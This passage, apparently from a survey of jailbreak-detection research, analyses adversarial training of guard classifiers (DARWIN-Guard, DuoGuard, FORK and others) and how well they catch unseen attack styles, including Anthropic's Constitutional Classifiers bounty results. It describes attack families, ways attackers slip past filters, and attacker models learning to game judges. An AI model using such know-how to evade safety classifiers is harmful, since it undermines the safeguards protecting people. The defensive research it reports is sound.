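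The training loss has two terms:

joint loss = average loss on disguised prompts + λ × average loss on the same prompts undisguised

The first term corrects the mistakes that the attacker found, and the second preserves what the classifier could already do. Suppose the classifier scores a plain harmful request at 0.95 and the disguised version at 0.05. The losses are 0.05 and 3.00, so nearly all of the loss comes from the disguised version. If correcting that score lowered the plain one to 0.50, the second term would rise to 0.69, and further training would raise the plain score again. Qi and colleagues set λ to 1, which gives both terms equal weight.

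The whole run is small, with only 500 disguised harmful prompts among its 10,000 examples.

To find out which parts of the loop matter, Qi and colleagues trained four other versions with the same budget and number of examples. The table gives average unsafe recall on nine public benchmarks, along with the score of Qwen3Guard, the starting point for DARWIN-Guard.

| Training | Average unsafe recall |
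|---|---|
| None (Qwen3Guard) | 84.7% |
| Static set of attacks, made in advance with 200 strategies | 89.6% |
| New attacks each round, fixed pool of 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| New attacks each round, fixed pool of 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| Growing pool, without feedback from the current classifier | 91.7% |
| Full loop | 95.0% |

The static set alone gave 4.9 points of the full loop's 10.3-point gain. Generating attacks against the current classifier, with the same 200 strategies, added 2.9 points, and the full loop added the remaining 2.5. Growing the pool without feedback did slightly worse than starting with all 200 strategies, so a larger pool doesn't explain the result by itself. Feedback shows the attacker which strategies the current classifier still misses.

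I trust the order of these results more than the exact gaps. The comparison reports recall but not false positives, so some versions may have gained recall by flagging more prompts overall. One benchmark, S-Eval, also accounts for about two-fifths of DARWIN-Guard's gain over Qwen3Guard, with recall rising from 52% to 90%. An average difference of two or three points between versions could likewise come mostly from a single benchmark.

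Qi and colleagues also saved the attacker and the classifier at seven stages, as the pool grew from 50 strategies to 200, and ran every attacker against every classifier on HarmBench. Later classifiers resisted earlier attackers better, so training on new attacks had not removed the protection against old ones. Attack success on held-out families also fell during the loop. But later attackers still beat earlier classifiers. The attacker saved at 150 strategies succeeded on 84% of requests against the classifier saved at 50. A developer who stops retraining is left with something like that earlier classifier while attackers keep adapting.

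### Other two-player systems

DuoGuard trains the attacker's weights as well as the classifier's. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, built it mainly to get training data in French, German and Spanish. The attacker is a generator that rewrites each labelled example eight times in a chosen language. The rewrites that the classifier gets wrong are added to its training data, and the classifier is retrained from scratch. The generator learns to prefer rewrites that caused mistakes over those that did not.

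The formal version adds a penalty to the attacker's side:

attacker's goal = average loss − β × (distance from the original generator)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The penalty discourages the generator from drifting into nonsense that happens to confuse the classifier. The generator's best response has a simple form:

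new probability ∝ original probability × e^(loss/β)

Suppose the original generator is equally likely to write two harmful prompts, which the classifier scores at 0.95 and 0.05. The second becomes 19 times as likely as the first with β at 1, but only 1.3 times as likely with β at 10. A prompt that the original generator would never write keeps a probability of zero at any β.

Deng and colleagues prove that if β is large enough, the two sides converge to an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing alone. The constants in their proof require β to be more than eight times the number of different texts the generator could write. With β that large, the generator would hardly differ from its original version. Training might well converge with a smaller β, but the theorem doesn't cover that case. In either case, the equilibrium wouldn't protect against disguises outside the generator's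 range.

DuoGuard's 0.5-billion-parameter classifier performs well, averaging an F1 of 74.9 on six English benchmarks, compared with 63.4 for the 8-billion-parameter LlamaGuard3. It's less clear how much the classifier gained from being trained against a generator that adapts to it. Its non-English scores had already risen substantially after the first round, which used examples from a generator that had not yet been trained against the classifier. Much of that gain may simply come from having more French, German and Spanish data, since English made up 81% of the original data but only 13% of the first round's synthetic data.

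*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test. It trains a guard to check an AI agent's actions against a written policy, such as a limit on bank transfers. The attacker draws on an archive of strategies. One run kept the archive fixed for ten rounds, while a matched run added new strategies that had got past the guard in training. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, for 535 episodes in which the agent proposed a violation and 535 harmless ones.

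| Guard | Violations carried out | Harmless episodes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 105 | 19 |
| Ten rounds, fixed archive | 58 | 36 |
| Ten rounds, growing archive | 44 | 40 |

Most of the improvement came from repeated training with the fixed archive. Letting the archive grow stopped 14 more violations but blocked four more harmless episodes. As with DARWIN-Guard, the adapting attacker helped, but it added less than the rest of the training. The total number of harmless episodes blocked doubled over the ten rounds, which recall doesn't measure.

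Some systems update rules or written guidance instead of the classifier's weights. *RvB* (2026) describes a loop that adds rules to a guardrail after each successful jailbreak, then sends it harmless queries to check that the new rules don't block too much. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) updates a library of written guidance for a language model that approves or rejects an agent's actions. The attacker in *FORK* reads every refusal message and adjusts its next attempt.

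In the test below, an attack counts as successful if the harmful action takes effect in at least one of five attempts. Without any guardrail, 95.0% of attacks succeed.

| Version of FORK | Attacks that succeed | Harmless tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No training, fixed refusal message | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| No training, refusals with explanations | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Trained against the initial attacker only | 35.8% | 64.2% |
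| Full training | 31.1% | 68.4% |

Training against an attacker that improves worked better than training against one that stays the same. But the untrained guardrail with a fixed refusal message stopped attacks about as well as the fully trained one. The benefit of training was that FORK could explain its refusals, which let the agent finish more of its harmless work without helping the attacker much.

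On the training tasks, average attack success fell from 51.0% to 36.5% after the first guardrail update and to 32.7% after the second. Later updates didn't lower it further, and it stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. Man and colleagues deployed the version from the second update. They had only 65 pairs of training tasks, so later gains may have been too small to see.

### When the attacker stops exploring

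An automated attacker tends to repeat whatever works. DARWIN-Guard receives 25 disguised harmful prompts per round, so if the attacker settled on three disguises, each would appear about eight times. The classifier would learn those three well but get no examples of any others.

DARWIN works against this by filtering out near-duplicate strategies and adding strategies from public platforms. Without those additions, the attacker could evolve strategies only from its original pool, and its success rate fell from 99.7% to 87.5% against Qwen3Guard and from 78.2% to 52.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures measure the attacker, not a classifier trained against it, but training against a weaker attacker will probably leave more gaps in the classifier.

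OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker against many different defending models at once, so that it can't succeed by learning the quirks of one. The defenders are main models, not guardrail classifiers, but an attacker trained against a single classifier could also succeed by learning its quirks.

Exploration can also stop because the defender is so strong that every attack fails, which leaves the attacker no successes to learn from. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), another study of main models, trains the attacker alone first so that the defender doesn't dominate from the start.

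### Forgetting old attacks

Each update changes weights that the classifier also uses to catch earlier attacks, so training it on a new jailbreak can make it miss older ones. Developers can guard against this by continuing to train on old data. DuoGuard retrains from scratch on everything collected so far, and Shang and colleagues mix saved examples into each new round. DARWIN-Guard's second loss term protects performance on plain prompts, but old disguises return to the training data only if the attacker uses them again.

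FORK keeps old attackers instead. Before each update, Man and colleagues work out which mix of past attackers would do best against the guardrails saved so far, and train against that mix. When they trained against only the latest attacker, the attack success rate on the main test rose from 31.1% to 36.2%. Each version had a single training run, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The effect is plausible, though, because the newest attacker wasn't always the most effective in the study's other results. Of four saved attackers, the third did best against the three earliest guardrails, the second against the next one, and the fourth against the last.

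A developer has to test for forgetting to detect it. *RvB* reports the guardrail's success against the latest attacks in each round, and that number could keep rising even if the guardrail lost its protection against the first round's attacks. The DARWIN study's grid of attackers and classifiers is a much better check.

### Rewarding the wrong mistakes

Disguising a harmful prompt can remove its harmful aim. If the prompt is still labelled "harmful", it is counted as a successful attack when the classifier correctly lets it through. Keeping only the classifier's apparent mistakes for retraining therefore raises the share of mislabelled prompts, and that share grows as the classifier improves.

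Suppose an attacker disguises 1,000 harmful requests, and 50 of them become harmless in the process. The classifier correctly passes all 50. The table shows what happens when the developer retrains the classifier on every request it passed.

| Harmful prompts missed | Real mistakes | Harmless prompts labelled harmful | Wrong labels in new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 2% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

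The attacker's error rate is 5% in both rows, but with the better classifier nearly three-quarters of the new examples would be mislabeled. DuoGuard adds only examples that the classifier appears to get wrong, so it depends heavily on its generator and filters to preserve the label. DARWIN-Guard also trains on disguised prompts that the classifier got right, so any wrong labels make up a smaller share of its training data.

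An attacker trained on rewards can make this worse, because it may learn that the easiest way to earn reward is to remove the harmful content from its prompts. Wallace and colleagues give invalid attacks a reward of zero and use both programs and language models to detect them. A judge that can be fooled is still a weak point, because the attacker has thousands of tries.

Agent tasks allow a firmer check. Man and colleagues inspect the simulated environment to see whether the harmful action took effect, and Shang and colleagues discard any case that their rule-checking program can't decide. A developer can't check a chat prompt this way because no program can look up whether a disguised question is still a request for the same dangerous help.

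Judges also limit which attacks the loop can find. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which presents a competing system, points out that Lattice, a self-updating guardrail, uses an outside classifier to find gaps in its coverage. An attack that both Lattice and the classifier miss never reaches the training data.

### Testing with the training attacker

When the same attacker supplies the training and test data, a good result may only show that the classifier has learned that attacker's patterns. The DARWIN grid has this limitation because all seven attackers are versions of one program with overlapping strategies. The nine-benchmark comparison avoids this because other researchers wrote the prompts, but those prompts are fixed and don't adapt to the classifier. Shang and colleagues test on scenarios kept out of training, but they generate the training and test requests with the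 same process.

Qi and colleagues ran their attacker, DARWIN, against four models that two other projects, MAGIC and LSA, had trained alongside their own attackers. Within 60 tries per request, DARWIN got a fully harmful answer to between 92% and 100% of requests. These were main models without a separate guardrail, and DARWIN succeeds against almost every target it is tested on. Even so, training against one adaptive attacker had left these models with little protection against another.

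Man and colleagues avoid part of the problem by training FORK against an attacker built on Claude Sonnet 5 and testing it against one built on GLM-5, a model from a different developer. DARWIN-Guard has not had an equivalent test. Qi and colleagues ran six rival attack methods against Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard but report no results for those methods against DARWIN-Guard, their own classifier.

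## Testing whether protection carries over to unseen attack styles

Developers can't test a classifier on attacks that don't exist yet, so they keep some known attacks out of training and measure how many of them the classifier catches. The meaning of the result depends on how much those attacks differ from the training data. The easiest test applies an attack style from training to new requests. A harder test modifies that style, and an even harder one uses an attack family that is missing from training. Researchers can also test on a dataset that someone else built.

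It's easy to overestimate how much test prompts differ from training prompts. Suppose a developer applies 20 disguises to 500 requests in 10 languages, then sets aside a random fifth of the 100,000 prompts for testing. Each test prompt is a new combination, but it will share its request with about 160 training prompts, its disguise with about 4,000, and its language with about 8,000.

### New requests in a familiar disguise

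To test on new requests, the developer must split the requests into training and test sets before disguising them. Otherwise the same request can appear in training under one disguise and in testing under another. The same problem can arise when two requests differ in wording but not in meaning. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) includes two almost identical example requests for bomb-making instructions. A program that treated them as different requests could put one in the training set and the other in the test set.

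A good score on new requests shows that the classifier hasn't just memorised its training requests, but it could still be recognising only the disguise. One defence that Peng and colleagues tested did well this way. A language model wrote regular expressions, which are search patterns for particular strings of text, and the system blocked any prompt that matched one. After one example of each attack, this defence cut attack success on new requests by a factor of more than 15. A search pattern can't recognise intent, so a big improvement on this kind of test doesn't show that a classifier recognises it.

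### Variants in the Rapid Response study

In November 2024, Peng and colleagues published a study of how well a developer could block a jailbreak after seeing it once. They protected three models (GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2) with Meta's Llama-Guard-2-8B as the input classifier. An attack counted as successful if another language model judged the guarded system's answer harmful.

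The researchers ran each of six attack strategies on 100 requests to collect training examples and on another 100 to test the same attack. They then ran a modified version of each attack on a third set of 100.

| Strategy in training | Change in the test variant |
|---|---|
| A language model refines the prompt until it works | Adds translated words, stray characters and misspellings |
| The request sits inside a table or program to complete | Puts it inside a paragraph |
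| An instruction to warn instead of refusing | Adds a second instruction that discourages refusal |
| A long series of examples of harmful answers | Uses more examples |
| Gradual escalation over several turns | Encodes the user's messages |
| A request written in code | Uses a different code |

The researchers gave a language model one successful example of each strategy and had it write 1,000 more attacks in the same style, aimed at other requests. They call this jailbreak proliferation. They then fine-tuned Llama Guard on about 5,000 to 6,000 of these jailbreaks and an equal number of ordinary prompts from WildChat.

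Fine-tuning cut attack success by 99.6% on the original attacks and by 93.6% on the variants, so the share of attack success that remained was about 16 times as large for the variants (6.4% versus 0.4%). The regular expressions lost much more of their effect on the variants, so the fine-tuned classifier had learned something more general than particular strings of text.

A second experiment measured how much the generated attacks helped. The researchers again started with one example per strategy but varied the number of generation attempts from zero to 1,000. When there were fewer attacks, they repeated them to keep the training set the same size. The average attack success rate across both the original attacks and the variants fell from 12% with no generated attacks to about 1.3% with the most. Since the training sets were equally large, the improvement came from the variety of the attacks.

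Using a more capable model to write the attacks also helped. Attack success was about 40% lower with the strongest generator than with the weakest, although it didn't fall steadily in between. Some of the generated attacks had lost their harmful aim. In one, a request for bomb-making instructions had become a request for help building a neighbourhood emergency warning device.

Peng and colleagues call the variants "out-of-distribution", but each one modifies a family that the classifier had trained on. The misspellings and stray characters added to the first strategy were also already in the second strategy's training examples. The overlap was more obvious for the attack built from long series of examples. That attack never got past Llama Guard on its own, so the researchers added a sentence to each example telling the classifier that the message was safe. A classifier could catch the longer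 variant by that sentence alone.

The false-positive test was also close to the training data. Peng and colleagues set the threshold so that the system's refusal rate stayed the same on the training set. The refusal rate on WildChat rose only slightly, but the harmless training prompts also came from WildChat, which the researchers acknowledge probably helped. They had no harmless requests that used any of the six attack strategies. The study is good evidence that one example of an attack can protect against close variants, but it doesn't show whether the protection would extend to a seventh strategy.

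### Attack families missing from training

A held-out attack family has to be absent from every stage of development. If the automated attacker trains on a family that the classifier doesn't, the attacker's prompts may still expose the classifier to some of that family's features. The data used to train the classifier's starting model may also have included the family.

The developer first has to decide what counts as a family of attacks. Wang and colleagues' *SoK* sorts jailbreaks into five categories: manual, optimisation-based, generation-based, implicit and multi-turn. Most of these categories describe how an attacker produces the prompt, which may have little to do with how a classifier reacts to it. The generation-based category contains both the mutated templates that Prompt Guard always caught and the prompts written by a language model that it missed 94% of the time. A test that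 held out the whole category would average those two results and hide the difference between them.

Qi and colleagues group attacks into families by mechanism instead of surface wording. They excluded some families from the attacker's development, the trials used to select its strategies, and the classifier's training. To build the test, they applied 30 strategies from the excluded families to 100 requests from AdvBench, another benchmark of harmful requests. They compared the strategies and requests with everything used in training, first with similarity software and then by hand, and removed duplicates. They also removed attacks that no longer carried the original harmful aim.

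An attack succeeded if the classifier labelled it safe. The attack success rate was 54% at the start of the full DARWIN loop, in which the pool of attack strategies grows in response to the classifier's mistakes.

| Version of the classifier | Attack success on held-out families |
|---|---|
| Full loop, first saved version | 54% |
| Last version, fixed pool of 50 strategies | 49% |
| Last version, growing pool without classifier feedback | 38% |
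| Last version, full loop | 26% |

Continued training against the same 50 strategies gave almost no protection against new attack families. Letting the pool of strategies grow lowered attack success by a further 11 points, and adding feedback from the classifier lowered it by another 12. Feedback raised average recall on the nine public benchmarks by only about three points, so benchmark results alone would not have shown most of its value.

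The exact rates are uncertain. If every strategy was applied to every request, the test had at most 3,000 prompts, but the 100 prompts that share a disguise are far from independent. With a correlation of 0.1 between them, the effective number of prompts is about 275, and the 95% range for the final rate is roughly 21% to 31%. With a correlation of 0.3, the range widens to about 17% to 35%. Strategies from the same family probably behave alike as well, and Qi and colleagues don't give the number of families. The differences between versions are somewhat more certain than the rates, because every version was tested on the same prompts.

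DARWIN's test uses one fixed selection of families and one training seed. A stronger design would leave out different families in turn. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026), a study of how to detect when traffic shifts to an unfamiliar kind of jailbreak, does this with ten sources and repeats each run with five random seeds. With the resulting 50 configurations, researchers can separate the effect of the chosen source from random variation between runs.

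Qi and colleagues also note that the attack families were "unseen" only in their own training. They started from Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba may have trained on some of those families. That could have lowered all the rates in the table, but it can't easily explain the gaps between the versions, since they all started from the same model.

There is less evidence about false positives. The final classifier does well on ordinary harmless questions, as described earlier, but the test included no harmless requests in the held-out disguises. Some of the fall in successful attacks, from 54% to 26%, could come from the classifier becoming more likely to flag strange text. The test prompts were also fixed in advance, so attackers couldn't try something else after being blocked. Attackers who can adapt might succeed more than 26% of the time.

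A narrower classifier did much better on new families. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes AdvGuard, which detects attempts to make a model reveal its system prompt. The researchers held out each of four attack families in turn. On average, AdvGuard caught 99.98% of attacks from the held-out family, with no false positives. Each test had about 1,000 harmless prompts, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.3%.

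The contrast with DARWIN probably comes from the task. All four of AdvGuard's attack families have the same aim, so training on three of them gives the classifier many examples of what the fourth is trying to do. DARWIN-Guard has to recognise violence, fraud, self-harm and many other harms, however they are disguised. AdvGuard's families are also named after the tools or papers that introduced them, and two tools can produce similar prompts, so the held-out family may resemble the ones used in training. AdvGuard's result shows that near-perfect transfer is possible for one narrow aim, but a developer shouldn't expect it from a general harm classifier.

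### How new Anthropic's held-out attacks were

In the best-known result on unfamiliar attacks, the share of jailbreaks blocked rose from 14% to over 95% in the automated test of Constitutional Classifiers. How much can be inferred from this about transfer depends on how the attacks were made and what the 14% represents.

Sharma and colleagues started with ten questions about chemical weapons and disguised them by combining jailbreak primitives, which are reusable components such as a role or an encoding. The primitives came from published attacks, Anthropic's attempts to break earlier versions, and text transformations such as translation. The researchers removed any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, so the test contained only disguises that a model could interpret.

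Some of the transformations also appeared in the classifiers' training data, so Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 attempts whose primitives and transformations did not. Some of these attempts were entirely new jailbreaks, and others targeted systems with classifiers. They are a stricter test than new combinations of familiar components.

It isn't clear whether the 95% figure comes from this stricter set. The paper reports it for "held-out" attempts, but Anthropic's company post gives the test size as 10,000 prompts. If the figure covers all 10,000, some of the disguises were familiar.

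The held-out attacks were also new only to the input classifier. An output classifier reads the answer, which may look much like the answers in its training data even when the prompt uses a new disguise. The output classifiers did better on the held-out set than on the familiar attacks, so the input classifier's own result could be weaker than the combined figure of 95%.

Some of the blocked prompts don't reveal the user's intent. The input classifier is instructed to flag every attempt to teach the model a cipher, regardless of what the cipher hides, and any dialogue too garbled to understand. A classifier could therefore do well on part of the test without identifying what the user wanted.

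The rise from 14% to over 95% is the difference between a system with no trained classifiers and one with two, so it doesn't measure the value of attack data either. No ablation isolates what the jailbreaks in the training data added.

The gain from a wider range of augmentations is indirect evidence that training on varied attacks helps protect against unseen ones. But larger input classifiers also had a smaller gap between familiar and held-out attacks, even though all sizes trained on the same amount of data. Some of the transfer therefore probably comes from the underlying language model, which can already read many kinds of disguised text.

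With thousands of attempts, the sampling error on a rate of 95% is less than one percentage point, but only for these ten questions. The classifiers might handle other chemical-weapons questions differently, and a few unusually easy or difficult questions could move the average considerably.

### Testing on another dataset

Training on several datasets and testing on another is easier than defining attack families, because the datasets are already separate. But a new dataset usually differs in its topics, prompt length and layout, and definition of harm, as well as in its attacks. It may also contain attack families that were common in the training data.

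In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied this test to probes that detect harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection. He assembled 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. He first tested the probes the usual way, on new prompts from the same datasets. Then he left out each dataset in turn, trained the probes on the rest and tested them on the one left out.

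He scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 on datasets left out of training. This means the share of pairs in which the harmless prompt scored higher rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. For probes on three other models, AUC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

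Six of the datasets had official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on new prompts from a dataset used in training with accuracy when that dataset was left out. Leaving it out lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 69.1% on one injection dataset, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. Results also varied between models. When a dataset of attacks on AI agents was left out, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of those attacks and the probe on a small Qwen model caught none.

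Part of the problem is that each dataset has a recognisable style. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's source 96.6% of the time. Since eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, a probe could get many labels right by recognising the source. The datasets with both kinds of prompt also had a large gap, so this shortcut can't fully explain it. Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, but AUC barely changed, and he doesn't claim that these features caused the gap. Seven methods for improving performance on new data, including reweighting the examples, also failed to close the gap.

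A classifier can transfer poorly to a new dataset without facing an unfamiliar attack style. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench when each was left out of training. Both datasets consist mostly of plainly worded harmful requests, so a developer who saw only the HarmBench figure might wrongly blame a new attack style.

False positives varied just as much. The same probe flagged 0.4% of the instructions in one harmless dataset and 17.4% of the emails in another, so a threshold chosen on the first could block harmless messages in the second at more than 40 times the expected rate.

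Data can still leak between datasets with different names, because their builders often reuse one another's material. Fomin merged two collections built around the same password-guessing game and checked the rest for near-duplicates. He also warns that datasets made by similar methods will make a classifier look better than it is.

Fomin's comparison with existing guardrails is more encouraging. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of the plainly harmful requests but only 28.9% of the jailbreaks, with a false-positive rate of 3.0%. At a stricter threshold of 0.9, Fomin's probe caught 59.5% of the jailbreaks, with a false-positive rate of 3.7%, even though it had never trained on the test dataset. Training on jailbreaks from other sources does seem to help with an unfamiliar collection, but the comparison isn't controlled, since the two classifiers also differ in design and policy.

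Whether a dataset counts as new also depends on the classifier. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes a test set that Meta built from sources outside the training data of its own PromptGuard classifier. The paper gives no scores for competing classifiers on this set because they might have been trained on the same prompts. When a company doesn't publish its classifier's training data, outside researchers can't tell which public benchmarks are new to that classifier.

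### New jailbreaks from old components

Some transfer could occur because new jailbreaks reuse old components. An attacker might combine a familiar role with a familiar encoding, or put a known false claim of authority inside a story. A classifier that has learned each component could catch the combination without recognising the underlying request.

Researchers build attacks by recombining components, as with Anthropic's primitives and DARWIN's mutated strategies. But they chose recombination as a method, so we can't infer from their examples what share of the jailbreaks invented by real attackers has the same origin. A test assembled from components will also favour a classifier that detects components.

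Recombination matters for coverage because most possible attacks that use a new component also contain old ones. From 20 components, an attacker can make 1,350 attacks that use one, two or three of them, ignoring order. Adding a 21st component makes 211 more attacks possible, and all but one of these also contain an old component that a classifier might recognise. The exception is the new component used alone. If classifiers work by recognising components, a simple attack based on a new idea could be more dangerous than an elaborate one that includes old components.

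A researcher should be able to separate component recognition from intent recognition by dividing the held-out attacks into those made entirely of components from the training data and those with at least one new component. If the classifier recognises only components, recall should be high in the first group and much lower in the second. If it recognises intent, recall should be high in both, provided the model can understand the disguised request. The 5,681 held-out attempts in Anthropic's test resemble the second group, but the output classifier and the rule against ciphers make the combined result hard to interpret.

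### Intent or disguise across the tests

The table lists the results roughly in order of distance from the training data. The last two rows differ in more than the attack family, so they don't simply continue the same scale.

| What is new in the test | Study | Result | False positives | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Peng and colleagues | Attack success cut by 99.6% | Slight rise on WildChat | 100 requests per strategy; harmless training prompts also from WildChat |
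| Version of a known family | Peng and colleagues | Attack success cut by 93.6% | Slight rise on WildChat | Some of the changes were already in training |
| Disguises, for the input classifier | Sharma and colleagues | Blocked: from 14% to over 95% | Up 0.38 points on user traffic | Ten questions; compared with having no classifiers |
| Attack families | Qi and colleagues | Attack success: from 54% to 26% | 2.4% on XSTest, 20.0% on JBB-Benign | Roughly 5 to 9 points either way; number of families unknown |
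| Attack families with one shared aim | *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* | 99.98% of attacks caught | None in about 1,000 prompts per test | Four families |
| Dataset | Fomin | AUC: 0.996 on familiar datasets, 0.912 on new ones | 0.4% to 17.4%, depending on the dataset | Simple probes only; topics and layout change too |

DARWIN's test is the most informative about whether classifiers learn intent or disguise, because it compares several versions of one classifier on the same attack families missing from training. The full-loop classifier's recall on these families should stay near its starting value of 46% if it learned to recognize particular disguises, and rise towards the 95% it averaged on the public benchmarks if it learned to recognize harmful intent. Recall reached 74%, a little more than halfway. The comparison with the benchmarks is only a rough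 guide, since many of their prompts have no disguise and are easier to catch.

The version trained on a fixed pool of 50 strategies ended at 51%, close to what the disguise account predicts. Repeated training on a small set of attacks seems to teach a classifier little beyond those attacks. Training on a larger set that changes in response to the classifier's mistakes teaches it something that carries over, but we can't tell from this test what that is. The classifier may have learned to recognize intent, or it may just have learned more attack components, since a pool of 200 strategies is more likely than a pool of 50 to share some with the missing families.

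A third possibility is that the classifier blocks strange text in general. This is less likely for DARWIN-Guard than for the classifier in the Rapid Response study, because nine out of ten disguised prompts in DARWIN-Guard's training were harmless. But none of the studies in the table reports how often a classifier blocked harmless requests in an unseen disguise. Qi and colleagues could measure this by putting 100 harmless questions through the same 30 held-out strategies. If the final classifier passed nearly all of them while still catching 74% of the attacks, there would be much stronger evidence that it detects intent. If it blocked a large share, much of the apparent transfer would come from blocking the unusual format.

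## Testing with human attackers, and the limits of any filter

The held-out tests used fixed prompts, so a classifier tends to do better on them than against people who can look at a refusal, change the prompt and try again.

In the automated test described in Anthropic's company post, 4.4% of the prompts got a harmful answer from the guarded system. If each new prompt had an independent 4.4% chance, the probability of at least one success in k attempts would be:

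1 − 0.956^k

If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 59% after 20 attempts and 99% after 100. Real attempts aren't independent, so someone who keeps rephrasing a blocked idea will do worse, and someone who learns from each refusal will do better. One harmful answer is also far short of a universal jailbreak. Even so, a low success rate per prompt gives little protection against a person who can keep trying.

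Old attacks are also a weak test of a new classifier. Sharma and colleagues took a tenth of the prompts from their first test with human attackers and ran them against several versions of the system. With both original classifiers, 0.5% of the prompts succeeded. A later pair of classifiers let even fewer through, while refusing about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, compared with about 44% for the original pair. But the attackers had never faced the later pair, so Sharma and colleagues warn that this result may not be representative. Many of the prompts were also weak, since even a helpful-only model gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of the prompts, probably because the attackers had changed the questions so much to get past the classifiers.

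### Designing a bounty test

In its bounty tests, Anthropic gives every participant the same list of target questions and asks for one method that gets answers to all of them. The choice of questions has a large effect on the result. In the first test, more than 30 reports got a passing answer to the easiest question, but only four got one to the hardest.

The developer then has to decide which answers are harmful enough to count. Sharma and colleagues collected answers from a helpful-only model and had a language model turn them into a rubric, a list of facts that a detailed answer would contain. A grading model gives the attacker's answer points for the facts it includes. If the helpful-only answers to one question earn 10 points on average, an attacker's answer would need 5 points to pass at half detail and about 10 at full detail.

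Participants mostly exploited the rubric instead of defeating the classifiers. Some reworded a question until it was almost harmless, and others asked for very long answers, which scored points by including so much material. Sharma and colleagues believe that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than those of an unguarded model. If so, the scores made the classifiers look weaker than they were.

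Payment affects what people look for. Participants in the first test could earn up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many questions it answered in at least half detail, so a fuller answer earned nothing extra. For most of the programme, they could revise a report once after learning which answers had passed. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 for each hour participants spent. Skilled security researchers usually charge much more, so a well-funded attacker could buy better help.

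Sharma and colleagues estimated those hours by counting the blocks of time in which each participant used the system, then adjusting the totals with a survey. They estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417, but published the total as "over 3,000". This was sensible because people may overstate their own hours. Queries are easier to count but harder to interpret, since a script can send thousands of similar prompts with little human thought.

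### The first bounty

Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Sharma and colleagues explained the system's design to participants and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

At half detail, nine of the 113 reports answered more than six of the ten questions, but none answered all ten. At full detail, no report answered more than five. The most successful participant reached six by combining the best results from several reports.

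The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which few people would have tolerated in a product. No participant in this bounty attacked a version with a normal refusal rate, which limits what this result can show.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count it against the classifiers, though a real attacker would still have had the answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* later listed this kind of bug among the lessons from deployment, because even a perfect classifier is useless if the surrounding software doesn't act on its output.

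### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers for chemical weapons content. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions, one level at a time. Anthropic's post reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Its graph also shows 339 people passing the first question, so the participant count may leave out those who failed it.

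Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four entrants did on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. A second entrant's jailbreak was borderline, because its author had to supply parts of the last answer in the prompt and make substantial changes for some other questions. The other two entrants got answers to every question, but their methods did not meet Anthropic's criteria for a universal jailbreak.

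In the automated test of a similar system guarded against chemical-weapons requests, no single text transformation got answers to all ten questions. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different questions, but the result is what we would expect if a fixed set of transformations misses the methods that people develop when they can experiment.

The most successful methods in the demonstration came from familiar classes: encoding, role play, replacing harmful words with innocent ones, and prompt injection. Anthropic's training data already included translations and known jailbreak techniques, though the published material doesn't list them all. Attackers may have got past the classifiers with new variants of old families. If so, a classifier can fail on attacks much closer to its training data than a held-out family would be.

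The demonstration was easier than a real attack. A grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and did not investigate people who kept triggering them.

The grader returned no grade for about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those on the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning it would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes. It regraded submissions from the two people who had stopped one level short.

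Anthropic's later post, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, attributes one universal jailbreak to a "bug bounty program". The first bounty produced none, so the phrase probably refers to the demonstration.

### The 2026 comparison

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, a January 2026 preprint, compares four systems that Anthropic tested with human attackers. Each test had eight questions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to at least six of them at half detail. The rates and 95% ranges below are calculated from the published counts.

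| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 21 |
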